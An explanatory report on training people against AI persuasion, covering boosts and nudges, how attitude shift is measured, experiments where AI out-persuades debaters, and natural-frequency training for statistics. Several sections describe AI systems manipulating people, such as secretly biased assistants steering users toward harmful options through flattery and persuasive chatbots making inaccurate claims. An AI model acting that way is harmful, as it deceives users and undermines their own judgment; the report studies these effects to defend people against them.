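# Training human competence as a defense against AI persuasion

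## What would it mean to train people against AI persuasion?

Training against AI persuasion means teaching people skills for judging what an AI system tells them when it is trying to change their views or choices. Researchers developed most of these skills for other purposes, such as reading medical statistics, managing money and spotting false news. The skills include restating percentages as counts of people, following simple decision rules, checking the source of a claim and recognizing common rhetorical tricks. Short warnings about how AI systems can mislead are a newer form of training. Other defenses target the AI system or its operator instead of the user, through laws, disclosure duties and technical limits.

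These defenses matter more now because conversational AI persuades well. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 percentage points. Political campaigns already use conversational AI. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that several firms were training chatbots to text voters in a candidate's voice before the November 2026 US midterm elections. A human usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over once the voter replies. One firm had sent 2.5 million texts by July and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat, used chatbots to text voters even though he described himself as "pretty against AI" in CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

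Suppose a voter replies to such a text and asks about the candidate's tax plan. Within half a minute the chatbot answers with a percentage, a source and a question about her finances. Training could help her at several moments, without any change to the chatbot. If she has learned that operators can prompt a chatbot to argue one side, she reads the answer as advocacy from the start. She can ask what the percentage is a percentage of. She can leave the conversation and look up the source, or notice that the chatbot has offered her two options and left out a third. And if she has a rule of never donating from inside a text thread, she does not donate that evening even if the pitch persuades her.

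### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, including by giving them reasons they can inspect. Manipulation is influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses instead of giving them reasons to assess. An AI persuader is an AI system that its operator has instructed or trained to move a person toward a given view or action, whether by giving reasons or by manipulation.

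*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation specifically for AI output. It defines output as rationally persuasive if it is likely to change someone's mind by providing relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Output is manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage the person's decision-making. Lying is one kind of manipulation, but a chatbot can also manipulate a lonely person by playing on their feelings without stating anything false.

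A good defense should stop manipulation and let good reasons through. This is partly a moral argument, because giving people reasons respects their capacity to think for themselves and manipulation bypasses it. There is also a practical argument. If the chatbot correctly tells the voter that the candidate opposed a bill she cares about, she ought to take that into account, and training her to ignore it would leave her worse informed. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, point out that AI conversations have also talked people out of conspiracy theories. A defense that blocked those conversations could leave people with false beliefs they would otherwise have given up.

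Rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues acknowledge with the example of a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise while also shaming the client's body. A less obvious problem arises when a campaign chatbot writes only true sentences but mentions only what favors the candidate. Human advocates do this all the time, and a listener who knows she is hearing an advocate can discount for it. If she takes the chatbot for a neutral assistant, she won't, and she will be misled. So whether one-sided facts amount to manipulation depends partly on what the listener knows about the speaker, which training can change.

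Resisting emotional appeals does not protect a person who accepts whatever looks like evidence. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) summarizes experiments in which supplying factual information was one of the strongest predictors of a chatbot's success. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but some were false.

### Boosts and nudges

Much of this training is a type of intervention that psychologists call a boost. According to Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017), a boost strengthens a competence that people already have or adds a new one. Its purpose must be transparent to them, and they can decline it if they don't share its aim.

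Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff contrast boosts with nudges. A nudge changes how options are presented in order to steer behavior, without forbidding anything or changing incentives much. An employer who enrolls all staff in a pension plan unless they opt out is nudging them, and most stay in because staying in takes no effort. As an example of a boost, they cite a course for owners of very small businesses. The owners learned to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to move cash between them only with a written IOU. At the end of the month, the business drawer showed their profit. This training had a larger effect than a standard accounting course. But it worked only for owners who paid attention and chose to use the rule, whereas automatic enrollment works on people who never think about their pension.

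Nudging depends on whoever controls the setting, so it needs a well-meaning designer, and the designer of a campaign chatbot works for the campaign. *Boosting* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2025) cites the presence of ill-meaning designers as a reason to doubt nudging. Lawmakers can regulate part of the setting. NPR reported that campaigns in North Dakota and California have to tell voters in the first message if they are talking to a virtual assistant. But no public authority controls every message a person receives. Boosting is meant to give people a competence they can use even where no label or disclosure rule applies.

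How far they carry it depends on the kind of boost. A short-term boost improves performance in one context only. Suppose a clinic's leaflet gives test results as natural frequencies, which are counts from one imagined population (8 of 107 people, say) in place of percentages. Patients will understand that leaflet better, but nobody has taught them to handle the next one. A long-term boost adds a skill that people can use at will, such as converting percentages into counts by themselves. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff offer a practical test for telling long-term boosts from ordinary nudges: take the intervention away. If behavior goes back to what it was, the intervention was probably a nudge, and if the change persists, it was more likely a boost. (A nudge that people meet every day can turn into a habit, in which case it has worked as a boost by accident.)

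Warnings are hard to classify as either nudges or boosts. Cass Sunstein, one of the two founders of the nudge approach, calls them "educative nudges". Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff reply that educative nudges and short-term boosts largely overlap. The label matters less than its implications for what an experiment can show. Orchinik and Rand showed people a few sentences about how AI can mislead, had them talk to an AI persuader, and then measured their views again in the same session. That kind of experiment can detect a short-term boost, but it cannot establish that anyone gained a lasting skill.

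### Can people learn to decide well?

Boosting assumes that ordinary people can learn to judge well with modest tools, which many psychologists would dispute. Both sides start from Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality, which holds that people make decisions with limited time, knowledge and computing power. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) contrast two ways of interpreting that idea.

The heuristics-and-biases program, which grew out of the work of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, treats these limits as a source of systematic error. People rely on mental shortcuts, or heuristics, that usually work but fail in predictable ways. On Kahneman's account, a fast, automatic system produces the errors, and a deliberate system is often too slow to catch them. Experts in business, medicine and politics make the same mistakes, which suggests that even years of practice don't eliminate them. Anyone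 who accepts this view will expect little from an hour of training and will prefer to redesign the environment.

Research on ecological rationality, a program closely associated with Gerd Gigerenzer, studies how well a heuristic fits its environment. A simple rule that ignores some of the available information can match or beat a complex calculation when knowledge is incomplete and the rule suits the situation. One reason is that complex models tend to fit chance patterns in past data and then do badly on new cases. If this is right, people can defend themselves with a few good rules and some sense of where each one works, without becoming statisticians.

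Herzog and Hertwig attribute some of the pessimism about human judgment to the design of the experiments. Studies in the 1950s and 1960s tended to give people repeated practice and feedback, and a review of that work took a fairly favorable view of people's intuitive statistics. The later heuristics-and-biases experiments mostly used written scenarios, with little feedback and no chance to practice. This is a fair point, but feedback is also scarce in AI persuasion. A voter who changes her mind after talking to a chatbot seldom finds out whether it misled her, so she gets little of the feedback she would need to learn. An AI persuader can also adjust to her replies, which makes it a less stable environment than a column of medical statistics. Herzog and Hertwig are themselves parties to this dispute, their evidence comes mainly from areas such as health, finance and online news, and they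 list large language models among the open questions.

### Decay, transfer and scalability

A warning that works for ten minutes in an online experiment could still be useless in an election. For training to be a lasting defense, it must reach many people, and its effects must decay slowly and transfer to new situations.

Decay is the loss of a training effect over time. If the voter takes a course in March and the chatbot texts her in October, the relevant effect is the difference between her and an untrained voter in October. Herzog and Hertwig found very few long-term studies of boosts. Trainers can slow decay with a booster, meaning a short repeat or reminder, but the cost of the training then includes the boosters.

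Transfer is the use of a trained skill on problems, topics or settings that were not part of the training. Someone who practiced on false health headlines may or may not think to apply the same skill when a friendly chatbot brings up taxes. Limited transfer might be enough against a fixed set of false stories, but a chatbot is harder to defend against because its operator can change its topic, tone and tactics by rewriting its instructions. Transfer also affects how well the existing research applies to AI persuasion, because much of the evidence on training comes from settings without AI.

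A training program is scalable if it can reach very large numbers of people at a bearable cost and still work. The cost can be bearable, since Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff cite boosts that take a few minutes and others that take a few hours. But a boost helps only people who can follow it and want to use it. Suppose a chatbot moves untrained people by 8 points on some scale and trained people by 4. If one person in ten takes the training, the average shift across the population falls from 8 points to 7.6. This limited reach is one reason Herzog and Hertwig want regulation of industry alongside boosts.

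### How researchers measure resistance

Researchers usually ask people to rate their view from 0 to 100, let them talk to an AI persuader, and ask again. The attitude shift is the change between the two answers, counted as positive if it moves toward the persuader's position. If training builds resistance, trained people should shift less than untrained people. In the candidate experiments that Vargiu and Nai summarized, a conversation raised support for the chatbot's candidate by around 2 to 3 points. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so knowing this did not eliminate the shift.

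Percentages can make a defense look stronger than it is. Orchinik and Rand found that people who saw no warning moved 8.42 points toward the AI's position. Warnings reduced that movement by 48 percent, which still leaves a shift of about 4 points. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a notice disclosing the chatbot's persuasive intent also cut the shift roughly in half, from about 13 points to 6.3. People who saw the notice still moved further than the voters in the candidate experiments, although views on policy may be easier to shift than views on Donald Trump.

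The 8.42-point shift is also a loose estimate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.5 to 16.3, and it varied a great deal between issues. When Orchinik and Rand averaged the effect of the warnings in points instead of percentages, the reduction was only 2.06 points. Some of the shift may not be persuasion at all. Their AI argued against the person's starting view except when that view was near the middle of the scale, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the second time, whatever happens in between. Warned and unwarned people can still be compared, since both groups drift alike, but this drift makes the percentage reduction harder to interpret. If 2 of 8 points were drift, a warning that removed 4 points would have removed two-thirds of the real persuasion instead of the apparent half.

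When the outcome is an act, such as giving money or accepting an offer, researchers may report the odds of complying, which are the number of people who comply divided by the number who do not. Halving the odds reduces the number of people who comply by less than half. If 50 people in 100 comply, the odds are 1, and halving the odds still leaves about 33 who comply. If only 10 in 100 comply to begin with, halving the odds leaves just over 5.

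Measures of attitude shift and compliance can't distinguish good judgment from blanket suspicion. A person who distrusts everything a chatbot writes will score well on both, but will also miss whatever the chatbot gets right. Discernment is the ability to tell misleading content from sound content. *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* (Guay, Berinsky and colleagues, 2023) measures it by having people rate a mix of true and false items, then subtracting the mean rating of the false items from that of the true ones. Training that lowers both ratings equally doesn't improve discernment, but it would look successful in a study with only false items. Since true news is far more common than false news on social media, such training could do more harm than good.

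The same idea applies to conversations. A proper test would include one chatbot that argues soundly and one that misleads, and would check that training makes people shift less toward the misleading one without reducing their shift toward the sound one. Orchinik and Rand partly addressed this by measuring trust in generative AI, which ended up 0.83 points lower on a 0 to 100 scale among people who saw a warning, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. But trust in AI is a general attitude, and every participant in their experiments talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade. The experiments therefore don't show whether a warned person would also resist a chatbot that had the better argument.

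## How does AI change people's minds?

Conversational AI persuades mostly by making many factual claims very quickly. Researchers concluded this after pitting AI systems against skilled people and varying how the AI argued.

### AI against skilled humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. The first three measured how text conversations, typically 14 minutes long, shifted people's attitudes on ten British policy positions. Each person talked with either an AI system or a human and wasn't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The researchers compared every persuader against that group, which removes most of the drift between the ratings people gave before and after the conversation.

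Ordinary online workers moved people 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 8.2 points more. To find more persuasive humans, the researchers ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 workers and invited the top performers back. These 87 people moved their partners 7.2 points, 5.6 fewer than AI. The researchers also tested 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people 8.3 points, 4.6 fewer than AI. Nineteen professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, trailed AI by 5.9 points.

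Averages can hide a few exceptionally persuasive people, but the researchers found none who clearly beat the AI. Their highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for AI.

They also coached 43 of the debaters, who came back for two four-hour sessions in which they could talk to the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The debaters could also see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they made about 54 percent more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. These debaters were learning to persuade, so the result doesn't show whether people can learn to resist persuasion.

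The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without that limit, the AI sent 294 words in under a second, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims the AI made from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Because length and speed changed together, it's unclear which mattered more. The experiment also held the humans back somewhat by not letting them paste in text, or type while they waited for a reply. A canvasser with a file of prepared answers might do better.

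In the fourth experiment, people talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers had instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The stakes were small, and people presumably find it easier to give away a pound they have just received from an experimenter than one of their own. Still, the result shows that AI can change what people do as well as what they say they think.

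### Many claims, some of them false

An earlier experiment had already suggested that the number of claims matters. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with people in the UK about 707 political issues, with one of eight strategies randomly assigned to each conversation. The simplest instruction, just to be as persuasive as possible, moved people 8.3 points. Other strategies included telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, and drawing out the person's views at length before arguing. Supplying facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points. Appealing to moral values and drawing out views both did worse than the simplest instruction.

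Hackenburg and colleagues then counted the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. That rate probably falls as the number of claims grows, since limiting the AI's speed and length in the later experiments removed about 25 claims per conversation but reduced persuasion by only 4.2 points. The rate is also only a correlation, because the researchers randomized the strategies and not the claims, and a model told to use facts may also change its tone and structure. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), which tested seven newer models, questions whether asking a model for more information always makes it more persuasive.

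Nobody knows yet why making more claims persuades people more. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong. What training should teach depends on the explanation. Teaching people to ignore the number of claims could help a lot if they are just impressed by length. But if a long list works because it contains an argument they find convincing, they need to be able to assess that argument, which is harder to teach.

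Personalization mattered much less than many people had feared. Giving the model a person's initial opinion, their reasons for it and sometimes their demographic details added only 0.43 points on average. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) found that when one side of a debate was more persuasive than the other, GPT-4 with personal information beat its human opponent 64.4 percent of the time. That figure compares a personalized AI with humans, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the personal information. Neither experiment gave the AI the information a long-used assistant might have, such as months of someone's private conversations.

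Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, using an AI fact-checker whose ratings they compared with those of professionals. But what made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the researchers told one version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive setups, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and roughly 30 percent of them, or six to seven claims, were inaccurate.

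The inaccurate claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. A plausible explanation is that a model pushed to produce claims runs short of accurate ones and adds inaccurate ones.

People are poor at noticing inaccurate claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to people's sense that the partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be perfect agreement). People who heard inaccurate claims felt they had learned as much as people who heard accurate ones. So believing a chatbot until something sounds wrong gives an untrained person very little protection.

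The experiments on candidate preference that Vargiu and Nai summarized had similar results. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), AI models argued for a leading candidate in the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A dialogue of three to five rounds shifted voters' preferences more than political advertising typically does. Facts and policy evidence worked better than talk about the candidates' personalities. According to Nature Asia, the models that supported right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although the researchers had told them to be truthful. An honest operator's chatbot can therefore still mislead voters, and do so more when it argues for one side than the other.

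These effects fade, though not completely. About a third of the effect in the election experiments lasted more than a month, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with the debaters and canvassers, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A single conversation in March will do little to change a vote in November, but one in the last week of a campaign could matter more, and so could a habit of talking to the same chatbot.

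### Why people argue back less

We usually object when another person tells us something we disagree with. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people objected less, and were persuaded more, when they believed they were talking to an AI. The participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or in the evening. The researchers told some of them that their partner was a chatbot and others that it was another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies and always argued against the participant's initial view.

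Tomaino attributes this to a belief that AI can't be persuaded. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than humans, and many said that AI has no real opinions or that its position is fixed in its code. They therefore saw little point in arguing with it. But objecting to a claim also makes a person compare it with what she already knows, which benefits her even if the other side never changes its position. If the finding holds up, it would be easy to teach people about this benefit.

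Whether people think they are talking to an AI may not matter for every topic. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay in-state college tuition, and it was equally persuasive whether it called itself a human or an AI. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports a similar result for conspiracy theories. Perhaps people argue back against anyone about immigration but don't bother to argue with an AI about morning exercise, though no experiment has tested this explanation.

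*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also raises the possibility that long, rapid messages left people less room to evaluate and rebut claims. The AI that beat the debaters made about 37 claims over roughly six turns, which is around six per message. If the voter from the campaign text objects to one claim in such a message, she leaves the other five unchallenged, and about six more arrive a second after she replies.

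### Charm and hidden aims

A chatbot can also mislead people without making many factual claims. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about purchases or personal conflicts, each with one good option and three harmful ones. Some people had an assistant that worked for their benefit, and others had one that secretly favored a harmful option. In the personal conflicts, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3 percent of cases with the biased assistant and 12.8 percent with the honest one.

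Another group talked to a biased agent that also had a list of psychological tactics, and the list made almost no difference to how often people switched. The agent's main tactic was making people feel good, which it tried in 45.8 percent of its replies in the personal scenarios. Only 5.1 percent used guilt trips. At least three-quarters of the people who talked to either kind of biased agent found it helpful. Someone who has learned to watch for pressure could easily miss an agent like this, because it is pleasant and seems to be on their side. The decisions were imaginary, however, and people may take more care with their own money and relationships.

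### Does this happen outside experiments?

In all of these experiments, researchers recruited people and put a persuader in front of them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that AI persuades very well in studies but finds no evidence that it does so outside them. Campaigns and intelligence agencies worldwide can use these models, so Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as it is in experiments, we should be able to see it working.

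One likely reason for the gap is that it is hard to get people's attention. Simon (2026) says in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* that this is harder than being persuasive. Chen and colleagues bought ads on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. The ads reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, a rate of just under 1 percent. The texting firm that NPR described had a similar rate. Based on their own rate, Chen and colleagues estimated that showing their ad to half of all American adults would win about 57,000 votes.

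Chen and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot costs $48 to $74 per vote gained, compared with $100 for video advertising. This comparison depends heavily on their assumptions that chatbots would be as effective in real life as in the experiment, and that video ads would keep only 1 percent of their experimental effect. The 1 percent figure was the lowest from any of the 12 experts they asked. The median expert said 14 percent, which would bring the cost of advertising down to about $7 per vote.

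Stafford points out in *Language models are persuasive* that if a chatbot pushes a voter one way, she will probably also meet persuasion in the other direction, especially during a campaign. Whatever led her to her original view also remains after the chat ends.

The most important reply to these doubts is that an AI persuader doesn't have to recruit strangers. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and a company that gave its own assistant an agenda would already have its users' attention. The 1 percent response rate is weak evidence about that case. Stafford's point also applies better to elections than to private decisions, because when an assistant recommends a loan or a supplement, there is often no rival campaign to argue the other side.

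Some of the reassuring evidence is also getting old. Chen and colleagues found chatbots about as persuasive as real campaign ads, but they used models from 2024 and early 2025. The newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* were more persuasive than such ads.

The lack of visible influence is hard to interpret. Private chats leave little public trace, and a shift of a point or two would be very hard to detect in an election result. But campaigns and the firms that sell to them have every reason to advertise a success, so their failure to produce one is some evidence that AI has had little influence. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, thinks AI probably doesn't yet beat professionals in the real world, but stresses that its current ability is hard to measure. On balance, chatbots that have to find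 their own audience currently look like a weak tool for swaying whole electorates. The experimental results are still a fair guide to what someone faces in a long conversation with a chatbot, and training would have to help in those conversations.

### Matching skills to routes of influence

AI may also change people's minds in two other ways, though there is less evidence for them. One is by using accurate numbers that mislead. The fact-checking in these experiments rated whether a claim was accurate, so a correct percentage that gives the wrong impression would probably have passed. For example, a chatbot could truthfully write that a medicine doubles the risk of a side effect when it raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000.

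The other is framing over repeated chats. Suppose an assistant always discusses taxes as a question of fairness and never as a question of jobs. No single message would look like an attempt to persuade, but after a few months its user might no longer think about jobs when she thinks about taxes. Chen and colleagues tested only single conversations, so their expectation that chatbots will become more persuasive as users come to trust them remains a prediction.

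The table pairs each route with a skill that could plausibly counter it, inferred from how the route works. One of these skills, lateral reading, means judging a source by leaving it and looking up what others say about it.

| Route of influence | Evidence from AI persuaders | Competence that could counter it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim volume: claims arrive faster than a person can weigh them | AI lost its lead over coached debaters when held to human speed and length (*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*) | Picking out the one or two claims that would settle the question, and following a simple rule such as never deciding during the chat |
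| Misleading numbers: a true figure gives a false impression | Not measured separately | Asking "out of how many?" and converting percentages into natural frequencies |
| False claims: errors pass unnoticed among accurate statements | About 30 percent of claims were inaccurate in the most persuasive setups (Hackenburg and colleagues) | Lateral reading |
| Rapport: a pleasant, helpful manner hides the operator's aim | Most people found secretly biased agents helpful (Sabour and colleagues) | Recognizing manipulation techniques, including friendly ones, and asking who runs the chatbot and what they want |
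| Framing over repeated chats: the same considerations always come up and others never do | Predicted but not tested (Chen and colleagues) | Asking what is missing, and looking for the opposing case somewhere else |

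## Does natural-frequency training protect against misleading numbers?

Training people to convert percentages into natural frequencies makes them much better at a kind of problem that most people get wrong, but much of the gain can disappear within two months. Nobody appears to have tested this training against an AI persuader. It could help there only if the persuader's case rests on statistics and the figures a person needs are available and true.

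### The method, step by step

Suppose a woman tests positive for a medical condition on a home test. A chatbot run by a company that sells a treatment correctly tells her that the test detects 90 percent of cases, that 9 percent of people without the condition also test positive, and that 1 percent of women her age have it. How likely is she to have the condition?

Many people would say about 90 percent, and medical training doesn't reliably prevent the mistake. *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* (Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues, 2015) describes an early study that asked 100 physicians a similar question about mammograms. Ninety-five of them put the chance of cancer at 70 to 80 percent, when the correct answer was 7.8 percent.

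Someone who has learned the method would work it out like this:

1. Imagine 1,000 women like her.
2. Divide them using the base rate, which is the share who have the condition before anyone takes a test. One percent of 1,000 is 10, so 10 women have it and 990 don't.
3. Apply the test to each group. It detects 9 of the 10 women who have the condition. It also gives a false alarm to 9 percent of the other 990, which is about 89 women.
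4. Look only at the women who test positive. There are 98 of them, and 9 have the condition, so her chance is 9 in 98, or roughly 9 percent.

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(condition, given a positive test) = (0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.09) = 0.009 / 0.0981 ≈ 0.09

The top of the fraction is the share of all women who have the condition and test positive. The bottom is the share of all women who test positive, whether or not they have the condition.

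The formula is harder to use because the chatbot's percentages describe different groups. The 90 percent is a share of the women with the condition, and the 9 percent is a share of the women without it. To compare them, she has to multiply each one by the size of its group, as Bayes's rule does. The counts already reflect group size, so it is easy to see that 89 false alarms outnumber 9 real cases because the healthy group is so large.

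Not every count has this advantage. "90 out of 100 women with the condition and 9 out of 100 without it" leaves out the base rate, as the percentages did, even though it sounds concrete. Hoffrage and colleagues therefore stress that a natural frequency is meaningful only in relation to the other counts from the same population.

Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Some think human minds evolved to learn from events they could count, while others think counts make it easier to see how smaller groups fit inside larger ones. *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* (Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson, 2026) reviews this dispute and describes an experiment by Sirota and colleagues that favors the second view. When both groups had diagrams, students who learned with wording about chances did about as well as students who learned with frequencies.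 They solved 64 to 74 percent of the problems after training and about 55 percent a week later. If the second view is right, the wording matters less than making the false alarms visible.

### How long the skill lasts

In 2001, Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer reported that a computer tutorial could teach this kind of reasoning in less than two hours. One group learned to insert probabilities into Bayes's rule. Other groups learned to draw the counts as either a tree that branches like the steps above or a grid in which each square stands for one case. According to Fenwick and colleagues, accuracy before training was close to zero. Right after training, median accuracy was about 60 percent with the rule and 75 to 90 percent with the frequency methods, and both kinds of training carried over to new problems. Five weeks later, the rule group's accuracy had fallen to about 20 percent, while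 the frequency groups had kept their gains.

*Explaining computation of predictive values* (Steckelberg, Balgenorth and colleagues, 2004) summarizes a longer follow-up that Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer also ran. After three months, people trained with a frequency tree scored 100 percent, compared with 57 percent for people trained with a probability tree. These results are striking, but the groups were very small and some participants didn't return for the later tests, so a handful of people could have changed the figures considerably.

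Motivation also mattered. When the researchers paid rule-trained people for correct answers, accuracy stayed at about 70 percent, and some participants said in interviews that they had reviewed the material to earn the bonus. So people can learn the formula, but they need a reason to keep practicing it.

Later studies mostly confirmed that students retain frequency methods longer than Bayes's rule, but they also found more forgetting. Kurzenhäuser and Hoffrage gave medical students a one-hour class. Two months later, 47 percent of those who had learned natural frequencies solved a problem correctly, compared with 16 percent of those who had learned Bayes's rule. In *Comparing Bayes's Theorem to Frequency-Based Approaches to Teaching Bayesian Reasoning*, Ruscio taught each of 113 students one of four methods and found no difference between the methods right after the lesson. After four weeks,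 the students who had learned Bayes's rule did worse than those who had learned frequency grids, frequency trees or two-by-two tables.

Steckelberg and colleagues got a much less encouraging result with 184 students who had no statistical training. The students worked through a written tutorial that used either a frequency tree or a two-by-two table of counts. With the tutorial in front of them, about 58 percent solved at least four of five problems. Four weeks later, without the tutorial, only 26 percent of those who came back solved that many. Part of that drop may come from taking the tutorial away rather than from forgetting.

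The students had kept some of what they learned. They could still put the figures in the right places in about two-thirds of the problems, but they did the correct calculation in only about a fifth.

The most informative retest is in *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025), a fairly large study with an untrained group and no dropouts. It randomly assigned 515 law and medical students to one of four computer courses or to no course. The courses took 32 minutes on average. The students were retested about eight weeks later, and their payment depended on returning. One course taught natural frequencies without a diagram. Another added a double tree, which splits the population by condition and then regroups it by test result, so that all 98 positive results appear in one place. A third used a unit square, which shows each group as an area, and the fourth used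 the probability tree that schools usually teach.

The table gives the estimated share of problems solved by a student with average mathematics grades.

| Course | Before | Right after | About 8 weeks later | Lead over no course at 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies with a double tree | 15% | 72% | 57% | 32 points |
| Probability tree | 15% | 58% | 38% | 13 points |
| Natural frequencies only | 15% | 56% | 34% | 9 points |
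| Natural frequencies with a unit square | 15% | 54% | 33% | 8 points |
| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% | – |

The untrained students improved by about 10 points just from taking the tests. Students taught with natural frequencies alone led them by 30 points right after the course but by only 9 points eight weeks later, and the law students in that course showed no detectable benefit by then. Students taught with the double tree kept about 70 percent of their initial lead.

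The ordinary probability tree did at least as well as natural frequencies without a diagram, which also complicates the conclusion that the effects of training last with counts but not with probabilities. Lasting benefit seems to depend on learning a diagram that people can draw again later. Right after the course, 79 percent of the double-tree group drew the diagram with counts in it, and 50 percent did eight weeks later. For the unit square, the share fell from 58 to 22 percent.

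Steib and colleagues accepted an answer only if it was within half a percentage point of the correct one. Someone who estimated "about 10 percent" in the example above would have failed, although the chatbot would be unlikely to mislead her. This strict scoring probably understates how much the training protects people. But the researchers also counted how often students mistook the detection rate for the chance of having the condition, the mistake that would make the 90 percent figure persuasive. Right after training, the three courses with diagrams had reduced this mistake more than the course on natural frequencies alone, which had reduced it no more than taking no course. Trainers who want to protect people against misleading numbers should therefore teach them to draw the double tree.

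### Why many people still fail

Natural frequencies help even people without training, but most still get the wrong answer. In a 2017 meta-analysis, McDowell and Jacobs found that 4 percent of people solved these problems when the numbers were probabilities, compared with 24 percent when they were natural frequencies. Fenwick and colleagues report from the same meta-analysis that adding a visual aid to natural frequencies raised the share to 47 percent.

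Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018), in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, examined why the other three-quarters fail. Many of the people they tested turned the counts back into probabilities and then got stuck in the harder calculation. Weber and colleagues suggest that years of school mathematics had taught these people to treat probabilities as the proper way to solve such problems. If so, training has to overcome that habit as well as teach people to reason with counts.

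The benefit also depends on skill with numbers. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, found that among 342 college students, natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers. This is a serious problem for a defense meant for everyone, because it may do least for the people who most need help. Diagrams may reduce the problem. In the Regensburg experiment by Steib and colleagues, students with weak mathematics grades gained about as much from the double tree as students with strong grades, at least in the short term. Fenwick and colleagues also describe a study in which most fourth graders, and most children with dyscalculia (a learning disability that affects arithmetic), solved such problems when they saw the counts as rows of icons.

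How figures are presented can matter as much as training. Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?*, tested 577 final-year medical students before and after a one-hour class, using one question with probabilities and another with natural frequencies. Correct answers rose from 34 to 64 percent on the probability question and from 68 to 89 percent on the frequency question. An hour of training brought students' scores on the probability question only to about the level they had reached on the frequency question without training. Feufel and colleagues recommend both training people and presenting figures as natural frequencies.

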